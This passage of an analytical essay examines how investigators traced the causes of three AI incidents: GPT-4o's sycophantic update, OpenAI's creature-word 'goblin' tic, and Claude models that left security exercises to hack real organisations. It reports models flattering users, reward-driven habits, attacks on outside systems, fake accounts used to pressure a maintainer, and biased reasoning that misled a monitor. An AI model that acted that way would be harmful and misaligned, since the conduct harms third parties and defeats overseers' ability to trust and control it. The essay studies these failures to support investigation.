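| Both changes | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 | Flattery |

If the developer tests each change alone, neither seems to matter. If the developer removes either one from the combined version, the flattery disappears, and that change seems to be the whole cause. Both are causes, because undoing either would have prevented the flattery. It makes no sense to ask what percentage each contributed.

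To isolate the causes, OpenAI would have to train versions with different combinations of the changes and give them all the same sycophancy test. The three changes it named allow eight combinations. OpenAI normally tests adjustments separately before combining them, so it may already have had five of the eight: the old model, three models with one change each, and the finished update. Each of the other three would leave one change out of the update. The May post includes no such comparison.

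Leaving out one change at a time would miss causes that can substitute for each other. If two reward signals were each strong enough to produce flattery, removing either one would leave the model as flattering as before. Testing versions with a single change would reveal this, so investigators need both sets. Ten changes would allow 1,024 combinations, but this approach requires only 22 versions: the old model, the full update, ten with one change and ten with one left out. Each version may need several training runs because chance affects training.

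Another version could test OpenAI's idea that the update weakened the primary signal. The company could keep the feedback signal and increase the weight of the primary one. It would fit the idea if the flattery stopped, but if the flattery continued at every reasonable weight, some other change was probably producing it.

### Other possible causes of the flattery

The system prompt is the easiest alternative explanation to test, because testing it requires no training. Investigators could run the old and new weights with both the old and new prompts. OpenAI's change to the prompt on Sunday night reduced the harm, but this doesn't show that an earlier prompt had caused it, because an instruction can suppress behaviour that came from training. The Georgetown brief recorded that one of OpenAI's model designers had pointed to a system message, but the May account doesn't include the prompt among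 the possible causes or explain why it could be ruled out.

Investigators can partly test the effect of memory in the same way, by giving the finished model identical requests with and without stored notes about a user. If the notes make the model more flattering, the comparison should reveal it.

The adjustments to GPT-4o's default personality are a more serious rival explanation. OpenAI mentioned them in April but left them out of the changes it listed in May, though that list was incomplete. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. On tasks where mistakes matter, the warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They also affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. A warmer personality might therefore have made GPT-4o more sycophantic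 without any reward from thumbs-up ratings. Testing this would require a version of GPT-4o with the personality adjustments but without the feedback signal.

Some of the flattery predated the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues that the update made an existing pattern much worse, so an explanation of the update can account only for the increase. The underlying tendency may come from ordinary preference training, because people often give higher ratings to answers that match their own views.

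Restoring the old version narrowed the search a little. OpenAI described that version's answers as more balanced, which suggests that the update had changed the model and that users weren't just noticing flattery more after hearing about it. But the company published no measured rate of sycophancy for either version. Outsiders had only a few days to collect examples before OpenAI withdrew the flattering version. They can't test its predecessor either, because OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o in February 2026, according to TechRadar's *Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity*.

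### Where the goblins were

OpenAI's goblin investigation began after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were apparently still rare, and the company wasn't especially alarmed.

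The number of times ChatGPT mentions goblins across all conversations can rise without any change in the model's habits. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reported that GPT-5.1 came with several new personality settings, including one called "Quirky". If more people had chosen a playful setting, mentions of goblins would have increased even with an unchanged model. To check this, an investigator has to count the words separately for each setting.

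OpenAI made such a breakdown after GPT-5.4 produced an even larger increase. The goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". This setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The ratio between the rate of mentions in Nerdy responses and the rate in all other responses was

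(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblins as a response in any other setting.

OpenAI argued that if the model had picked up "goblin" from a general internet trend, the word should have spread more evenly across settings. OpenAI knew how many responses each setting produced, so it could calculate that an even spread would put roughly 2.5% of the mentions in the Nerdy setting. The actual figure makes that version of the trend explanation very unlikely. The number of Iranian authors who used "vegetative electron microscopy" supported a similar argument, but in that case nobody knew how many papers by other authors had used the same tools.

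The uneven distribution shows where to look for a cause, but several causes could have produced it. The Nerdy prompt tells the model to use playful language, which might lead even a model never rewarded for mentioning goblins to mention them. People who choose the setting might ask about fantasy games more often than other users do. Even an internet trend could produce an uneven distribution if it were confined to the kind of playful writing that the prompt calls for.

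Axios noted that ChatGPT had offered a "Nerd" setting before GPT-5.1, so the Nerdy prompt can't easily explain the timing. To test whether users' interests were the cause, an investigator could send the same requests with and without the prompt. An outsider could also check for a general trend by counting mentions of goblins in recent web text and in the output of other companies' models.

### The reward for creature words

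Because mentions of goblins seemed to increase from one model to the next, OpenAI suspected the part of training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare how the reward signals had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and answers to the same task that didn't. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

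This is stronger evidence than the concentration in one setting. Comparing answers to the same task removes the effect of what users like to ask about. The scores are also a different kind of record from the counts in live conversations, so the two support each other, as the iridium and the shocked quartz did. The comparison also identifies something that could have made the habit grow during reinforcement learning.

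OpenAI didn't say how many datasets it checked or how much higher the creature answers scored. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with creature answers scoring higher in 16. If the signal were equally likely to favour either kind of answer and the datasets were independent, creature answers would score higher in at least 16 of 21 about 1.3% of the time. Someone who searched 20 unrelated signals would have about a 23% chance of finding at least one result like this. But OpenAI already had a reason to suspect the Nerdy signal, which makes a coincidence much less likely, and more datasets would make it less likely still.

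The reward signal may have favoured the creature words themselves or the playful passages in which they appeared. Either would make goblins more common. OpenAI could test which by replacing only the word "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same answer and scoring it again. A reward that favours playful metaphors in general could encourage other creature words even after goblins were removed. OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

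Nobody had intended to reward goblins. Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, argue that this kind of accident is hard to predict because a reward compresses many aims into one number. The developer can see that an answer scored well, but not which feature raised the score.

### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in other settings. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For instance, if one had tripled from 2% to 6%, the other might have gone from 0.02% to 0.06%.

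This result also counts against the prompt alone being responsible, because the prompt stayed the same while the rate under it increased. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. That is reasonable, but something else in the same training could have raised both rates. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would test this, but OpenAI reports no such run.

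The goblins might also have come from earlier messages in the training conversations, a possible source that OpenAI doesn't discuss. To reduce their model's emoji use, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from its answers before the reward model scored them. The average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier messages in each conversation. If OpenAI's training conversations already contained goblins, its models might have picked them up in the same way. OpenAI could test this by removing the creature words from those earlier messages while keeping the Nerdy reward.

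An outside experiment suggests that transfer to other prompts is possible but far from automatic. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained small open models on answers that always mentioned goblins. A model trained with the opening line of the Nerdy prompt mentioned goblins 61.9 percentage points more often under that prompt than it did on average under other prompts. Averaged across three persona prompts, goblins appeared in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under others.

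The result changed when the researchers first trained the model to mention goblins with no system prompt. Persona training then brought the rate to 72.8% under the training prompt and 68.0% under other prompts. Much of the 68.0% came from the earlier training, which had already brought the rate under other prompts to 46.4%. But persona training now raised the rate there too, whereas it had barely done so without the earlier stage.

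These models learned from example answers rather than rewards, so the experiment doesn't reproduce what happened at OpenAI. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a flawed reward that let a model cheat on programming problems. The model learned to cheat in 49.8% of answers under its training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. This supports OpenAI's general point that a reward given under one prompt can change behaviour under others.

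The goblins also spread through reused outputs. Developers often take answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them as examples in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate them. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favoured playful answers, some of those answers contained goblins, and the company then used some of the model's answers as examples. Each round made the model more likely to produce goblins, which could then enter the next set of examples. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that once ordinary training has taught a model the habit, later rewards under a persona prompt may spread it much more widely.

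### GPT-5.5 and the attempted cure

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Based on the earlier figures, total mentions of "goblin" should have fallen by about 66% if the former Nerdy responses came to contain goblins only as often as the rest. A drop of that kind confirms that the Nerdy prompt was causing many of the mentions, but it can't show where the model had learned to make them.

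GPT-5.5 is more informative because it never had a Nerdy setting after release. It still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even with the Nerdy responses excluded, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and a search of its fine-tuning examples found many containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

Those examples are a likely source, but only retraining without them would prove it, as with the misread journal pages. Such suspicions can turn out to be wrong. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to stop an open model from telling people "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained the relevant words, but when the researchers removed the 10% that several methods had picked out as responsible and retrained the model, it used the phrase as often as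 before. By contrast, when Goodfire filtered OLMo 2's training examples, the harmful behaviour became less common.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and also filtered creature words out of the data. Making both changes is a sensible way to get rid of the goblins, but if the goblins do disappear, we won't know whether the reward or the reused answers mattered more. Two more training runs, each with only one of the changes, would separate their effects. The GPT-4o update presented the same difficulty because OpenAI had also changed several things together.

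### What outsiders could check

Before OpenAI explained the goblin habit, outsiders found a clue in the public files for Codex. The instructions for GPT-5.5 included an order never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* noted that the order appeared twice. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes Ethan Mollick, who reasoned on 28 April that because such prompts are usually as short as possible, the model would probably mention goblins a lot without the order. He was right about the habit, but the instructions contained no clue to the Nerdy reward.

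| Claim | OpenAI's evidence | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Goblins became more common with GPT-5.1 | Word counts from ChatGPT | Send the same requests to older and newer models, if both are still available |
| The Nerdy setting produced most of them | Counts for each setting | Compare answers with and without the published parts of the prompt |
| The Nerdy reward favoured them | Scores of answers from training | Nothing directly |
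| The habit spread to other settings | Rates during training with and without the prompt | Run similar experiments on open models |
| GPT-5.5 kept the habit | Word counts, staff tests and fine-tuning examples | Remove the order from Codex's instructions and see what the model writes |

OpenAI made the last of these checks easy by publishing a command that starts Codex without the order. But outsiders cannot check the reward comparison, which is the most important step in the explanation. If OpenAI released the scores from each dataset, labelled by whether the answer contained a creature word, outsiders could recalculate the 76.2% without seeing users' conversations or learning how the reward works.

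## Claude's attacks on real systems: a first explanation withdrawn after further tests

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had attacked real organisations during security exercises that a configuration error had left open to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 and an unreleased research model broke into the systems of other companies unrelated to the exercises.

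Anthropic had complete transcripts, the models' weights and the records of their training, which is almost every kind of trace an investigator could want. The transcripts established what the models had done but not why, and Anthropic withdrew its first explanation about six weeks after giving it.

### The July explanation

Each exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access but set no limits on where they could look. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the attacks to the false statement about internet access. The models mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise, which Anthropic called "arguably" reasonable. Anthropic judged the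 incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

For Mythos 5, the main evidence was its chain of thought. Early in the run, the model wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI, the public registry for Python software, would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it could reach was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that issued the security certificates and partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. When security scanners installed its package, the model took them for scripted actors.

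The explanation never fitted Opus 4.7 well, because in all four of its runs the model recognised that its target was real and carried on anyway. Anthropic reported this in July, and also said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, regardless of what it believed.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had meanwhile found a similar incident in its own tests, in which Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the Institute's researchers said in August that they weren't yet sure when the model understood that its actions were real.

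On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggested that the models had been reckless and may have interpreted the evidence to fit their original belief. It left open whether they had knowingly disregarded signs that the internet was real. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the company's July claim about Claude's beliefs. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

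### Four explanations for one sentence

Suppose a model writes "this is a simulation" and then attacks. At least four explanations could account for that sentence, and they lead to different predictions about what happens when there are stronger signs that the internet is real.

| Explanation | What stronger signs should do |
|---|---|
| Honest mistake: the model misjudged the evidence and would have stopped had it known | Change what it writes and stop the attack |
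| Biased reasoning: it favoured the reading that let it continue | Little, until the signs are too plain to explain away |
| Indifference: the answer made no difference to what it did | Change what it writes but not what it does |
| Concealment: it had registered that the internet was real and wrote otherwise | Little, since it already had the information |

The July report had relied mostly on sentences that all four explanations predict, so those sentences had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The explanations can also overlap. For example, a model's reasoning may be biased because the model prioritizes the flag over the answer.

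"Belief" is shorthand here for whatever in the model makes it act as it would if the internet were simulated. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give its own account.

### Reading the chain of thought

The Mythos 5 transcript contains almost 1,900 actions, most of them preceded by reasoning text. Anthropic found only three cases, about 1%, in which the model clearly described new evidence as a sign of the real internet. In 72% it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in 27% it didn't address the question. In one of the three cases, the model responded to PyPI's defences against bots by writing that this "smells like the REAL internet". At the next step it decided, fairly confidently, that the internet was simulated.

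In five other places, Mythos 5 responded to signs that its environment was real by noting that its next step would work either way. In none of them was the model weighing a harmful action. For a purely technical step, the remark may simply be true, even though it sounds indifferent to whether the environment was real.

The model's actions are better evidence against an honest and careful mistake. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI, so it sought a phone number to get the address, then looked for cryptocurrency to get the number. Few people designing an exercise would plan such a series of steps. Yet Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real.

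Reasoning text can also leave things out. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) placed several models in simulated continuations of UK AISI's incident. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model either never processed the possibility of harm or did so without writing it down, and we can't tell which from the text.

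Other runs of the same model can help a little. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) treat reasoning text cautiously for this reason and compare it with similar runs. In one of their simulations, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead investors without writing that this was fraud. In a similar run, it identified the problem and refused to send the misleading notice. The second run shows that the model could recognise the problem, but not that it did so in the first.

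Anthropic also found that reasoning text can mislead even a reader who has the rest of the record. One of its monitors, a Claude model that reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake, much as it had led Anthropic's staff to conclude in July.

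### The evidence one piece at a time

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the transcript, without the preceding context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, compared with the 1% that the model had labelled that way during the incident.

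The gap rules out one simple version of the honest-mistake explanation, that Mythos 5 couldn't tell a real system from a fake one. But the gap overstates the bias. The copies were asked directly whether the system was real, while the original model could skip the question and did so in 27% of cases. The copies also hadn't read the prompt, which said there was no internet access, and that is a good reason to expect a simulation.

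Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prompt justifies odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and that each result is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one result the odds are still almost 50 to 1 for a simulation, so a model would be right to dismiss it. Ten independent results multiply the odds of the real internet by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes them about 10 to 1 in its favour. The prompt could therefore justify discounting the first few signs, but not nearly all the signs Mythos 5 saw over hundreds of actions.

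The results weren't independent, because a sufficiently faithful copy of the internet would produce all of them. This made the hypothesis of an elaborate simulation hard to rule out. But each additional website, payment page and security scanner made the necessary copy larger and less likely to exist. Giving the copies of Mythos 5 the original prompt along with each result would show how much of the gap the prompt explains.

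The research model had a smaller gap. Separate copies of it judged 66% of the evidence to be real, while the model itself judged 31% to be real in its own transcript. Anthropic points out that this comparison covers only a stretch where the model was debating the question, which Mythos 5 hardly did.

The UK AISI incident provides another sign of bias. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer it was attacking was an AI agent because the project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues call this inference invalid because a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one favoured a simulated maintainer. Careless reasoning alone should have produced some errors in the other direction. However, the maintainer was real, and arguments for a true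 conclusion are more likely to be sound, so fewer errors would be expected in that direction even without bias.

### Interrupting the model with questions

Anthropic next cut the transcript off at many points, inserted a question from a human, and sampled Mythos 5's answer. At about action 70, shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250, about 15% did, and the figure was close to zero when the model published the package around action 1,400.

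The model had been gathering evidence of a real internet throughout, so an unbiased reader of the transcript should have become more convinced that the internet was real, not less. The rate also changed abruptly at compaction, when the software replaced the transcript with a summary to save space, jumping from near zero to about 40% after the second compaction. The evidence hadn't changed at that point, only the text the model was given.

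Two further comparisons gave weaker results. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers just after a dangerous action and in 17% after other actions, a difference that could easily be chance. When the question described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the rate rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the model holds back such concerns when it writes to people. But the promise of privacy might also have prompted the model to confess something, whatever it would otherwise have answered.

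When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the concession and insisted that everything was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or limited what it was doing. In one exchange it gave a 5% probability that the target was real. When asked why it was proceeding, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%.

The model may have contradicted itself because it had no settled belief to report. It generates each answer afresh from the text so far, including any challenge to an earlier answer. Anthropic therefore goes too far in arguing that when answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. The direction of the change is more informative, because the question moved the estimate towards the number that justified carrying on, even though it contained no new evidence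 about the target.

The wording of the questions affected the answers throughout. "What's going on?" often produced a different reply from "Are you connected to the real internet?" A pointed question can introduce a consideration that was missing when the model acted, so an admission in reply is poor evidence that the model had considered it then. Even so, Anthropic says that it trusts reasoning text and follow-up answers more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, but that experience didn't prevent the mistake in July.

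### Editing the transcript

Anthropic tested the explanations with edited reruns, which don't rely on the model's account of itself. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at action 58, when the model was still exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. In some reruns the researchers added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, and in others they added signs of a fake one. They then followed the model for five turns.

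At action 67, signs of a real system increased how often the model wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% of reruns to 88%. It acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of reruns with or without those signs. In one rerun, it wrote that the registry looked real or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

The result fits indifference better than an honest mistake, since correcting a mistake should have reduced the attack. But when Anthropic added a single line stating that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model stopped pursuing the upload by its original route in every rerun. In 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated registry to use instead, which a wholly indifferent model would not have done. Together, the two results favour biased reasoning, in which the model continued as long as any room for doubt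 remained.

In another test, Anthropic measured how long an instruction keeps affecting the model's behavior. It inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then varied the number of model turns between that message and the next action.

| Turns since the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
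| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model keeps doing what it has just been doing, and found the same pattern in the other two models. The percentages are consistent with as few as 20 reruns per row, so the smaller changes between rows may be chance, but the fall from 90% to 40% is large. Momentum could explain that fall, but any instruction might also lose force as more text follows it. Replacing the three turns of hacking after the reminder with three turns of neutral material would separate the two effects.

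Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary that Mythos 5 received after a compaction, just before it submitted its malicious code. They added up to 16 details suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked, the model said more often than not that an attack would harm someone and was out of scope once about four of these details were included. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

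This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain line was enough. The incidents differ, but so does the position of the information. Anthropic's line was in the latest result, whereas the summary fell further back as the model worked for up to 50 turns. An effect that fades, as the scope reminder's did, would explain both findings.

Mythos 5 was not the only model with a gap between its answers and its actions. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap depends on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. They suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they couldn't check this because they had no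 access to the training.

One difficulty with all these reruns is that another AI model wrote the replies from the supposed internet, so a model was right if it wrote that the situation was simulated. UK AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of its study because that model noticed the simulation too often. Anthropic's reruns also began partway through a transcript. Where the earlier part already contained harmful actions, the model may partly have been continuing them.

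### Reading the activations

If a model is concealing something, what it writes should differ from what it represents internally. Anthropic looked for such a difference with two interpretability tools. A natural language autoencoder turns a set of activations into a paragraph describing them. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

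In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the template lens detected words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. The autoencoder's descriptions were a clearer hint, indicating that something was real at 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model explicitly referred to a simulation. At one point the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page when, according to the description, a real one had loaded.

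That 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often "real" would appear in the tool's output for an exercise that was sealed off. If that rate were also about a fifth, the finding would be uninformative. The word could also mean that the page looked authentic, which a model might represent while still treating the page as an imitation. The autoencoder can also confabulate, producing a fluent description of something that isn't there.

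Anthropic applied the same tool to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless. In 103 of them, about 4%, the tool's descriptions repeatedly indicated rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this phrase may have a benign meaning and describe only what the text does, since the model was arguing that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have carried on afterwards. Sincere but mistaken reasoning could also produce such a description.

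Anthropic did make a comparison for the research model. It asked the model whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real, and the model said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, the model continued with the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated, and 10 of the 210 showed the rationalisation signal. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. Those answers are the right kind of control, but there may have been few of them. If there were only the 15 remaining answers, a signal that occurs in 10 of 210 answers would be absent from all 15 about 48% of the time.

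Anthropic calls the interpretability results inconclusive by themselves and only weakly suggestive. They point to the same conclusion as the follow-up questions, but the two methods aren't independent, because both were applied to a model that had just written an argument for continuing.

### Similar conduct, different reasons

All three models left their exercise, found a real organisation's system and broke into it. The reruns indicate that they did so for different reasons, and that different changes would have stopped them. A database that recorded only what they did might put them in one category.

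| | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wrote about its target | Simulated | Simulated, until it recognised a company's name | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Did it check? | No systematic tests | Tested at length, then drew the wrong conclusion | Almost never questioned its permission |
| Edits that changed little | Certificates and other signs of a real system | A neutral sentence placed in its reasoning | A record showing that the company had existed for years |
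| Edits that stopped it | An explicit statement that the host was real | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | A note from the operator prohibiting access |

Opus 4.7 had been looking for a fictional company and found a real one with nearly the same name. When asked, it said 89% of the time that this was a real operating company and 75% of the time that it had permission. It touched the site in 69% of reruns, and in 67% when a domain registration record for an established business was added. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read the site. A prohibition from the operator cut the share to zero.

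The July explanation was therefore wrong about Opus 4.7 in a different way than about Mythos 5. Opus 4.7's conduct depended on whether it had permission, and it had assumed it did because of the shared name and because it could reach the site. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not. Those questions were strongly leading, so the edited reruns are better evidence.

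The research model came closest to making an honest mistake. Its assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, so its task was impossible. It used about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and found some evidence for and against. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica, and did so again in 75% of reruns of that part of the session. When Anthropic later suggested that it had been biased, it at least partly admitted this every time.

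The impossible task seems to have contributed to the attack. In another set of reruns, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the exercise without penalty if its environment had failed. The model quit within four turns in every run that started from the discovery that the target was down, and within ten turns in 40% of runs that started from the later debate about the internet. A way out of the exercise would probably have prevented this attack, so the lack of one was also a cause, for which the test's designers were responsible.

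### A decision to stop that seldom recurred

The research model eventually recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and ended its attack. In July Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign. The model was the newest of the three, and the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, although Anthropic said it would need more tests to be confident.

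Anthropic then restarted the model many times from the moment of recognition and followed it for up to ten actions each time. The model stopped in only 5.5% of these reruns and continued in the rest, despite having the same evidence.

One observed stop was reasonable evidence when nothing else was available, because a model that stops 90% of the time is about 16 times as likely to stop in a given run as one that stops 5.5% of the time. But the result of a single run depends partly on chance, and investigators could repeat the run.

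The reruns show that the model was unlikely to stop at that moment, but not whether it would have stopped eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, the probability of it stopping within the next 200 would be 1 − 0.945²⁰, or about 68%. If its decisions were closely linked, so that continuing once made it continue again, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, but the momentum effect gives some reason to fear the second.

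Whether the model stopped depended on the evidence as well as on luck. When the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, or otherwise made the details look fake, the model never stopped. When they started its reasoning with a sentence asserting that the situation was real, it stopped every time, and when the sentence asserted that it was a simulation, it continued every time. A neutral sentence raised the stopping rate to 14%, so intervening in the reasoning may itself have had some effect.

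Later tests gave mixed evidence on whether newer models behave better. Anthropic gave several models the research model's transcript up to the point where it had begun to attack its neighbours on the network, and had each continue for a single turn. The older Opus 4.6 declined to proceed about 85% of the time, whereas the newer Opus 5 almost always went ahead. Mythos 5.1, which is newer than the models in the incidents, declined about 75% of the time. Because the models were continuing another model's transcript, these responses may not reflect what they would have done from the beginning.

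A fourth incident, which the July search missed, doesn't fit a simple trend either. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but a software fault prevented this. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into an outside party's machine. Anthropic found the incident only in August, while collecting transcripts for outside investigators. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

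### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic also looked for the source of the biased reasoning in the training of Mythos 5 and other models, but found no single root cause.

Reinforcement learning was an obvious possible cause. If training had rewarded convenient excuses, they should have become more common as it went on. Anthropic's classifier found mild forms in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late in training. In the most common form, the model noticed that it was breaking a rule but reasoned that the tests wouldn't detect it. The falling rate is evidence against a general incentive to make such excuses. It is weaker evidence about severe cases, because Anthropic found nothing in training close to the incident in severity, and a mild excuse in a coding task may have little to do with it.

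The researchers also searched Mythos 5's training episodes for the excuse it had used. In about 0.025% of them, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the website or application was simulated. Some of these tasks were faulty, and their intended solution was unavailable. In one task, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's card and justified this by saying it was in "a sandbox anyway".

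In those tasks the model was right that it was in a simulation. Anthropic suggests that because so much training takes place in simulations, its models may lean towards that conclusion whenever they are unsure. This would explain why Mythos 5 kept reaching it on the real internet. But the explanation fits Opus 5 less well. Late in its training, Opus 5 used the simulation excuse in 0.21% of episodes in the group of computer tasks where Anthropic measured it, compared with 0.14% for Mythos 5. Yet Opus 5 scored much better than Mythos 5 in later tests of biased reasoning.

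In August Anthropic had put more emphasis on reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task properly. It had deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed such cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its permitted environment and attacked outside systems, including in a scenario based on the incident involving OpenAI's agents. Mythos 5 never carried out the attack in that scenario. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but Mythos 5 may have acquired its tendency differently.

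The best evidence about training comes from Anthropic's comparison of two continuations of the same run. Both started from a version of the model midway through reinforcement learning. One became Mythos 5, and the other included more alignment environments, which are training tasks that teach a model to respect limits. Some of these tasks are impossible to complete properly, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. The researchers tested the midway version and both continuations in 12 simulated scenarios and scored their reasoning for bias from 1 (least) to 10 (most).

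| Version | Median score | Mean score, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 6 | 5.2 |
| Branch with more alignment environments | 2 | 2.8 |
| Mythos 5 | 4 | 4.1 |

The branches shared everything until they split, so a difference between them must come from what followed or from chance. Comparing branches avoids most of the differences in data and design that make it hard to compare one generation of models with another. OpenAI's account of the goblins included no such comparison.

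The comparison shows that alignment environments can reduce biased reasoning in simulated tests, but it does not identify what caused the bias. The bias was already present at the shared starting point, so something earlier must have produced it. The scores also come from an AI grader, and it is unknown how a drop from 4.1 to 2.8 would have changed Claude's behavior during the incident.

The branches are relevant to a decision Anthropic made before releasing Mythos 5. It had trained two versions, one with a few early alignment environments and one without them. Staff doubted the quality of these environments and had weak evidence that they made the model lazier. Anthropic released the version trained without them, which did slightly worse in alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between runs, and which employees found much more usable.

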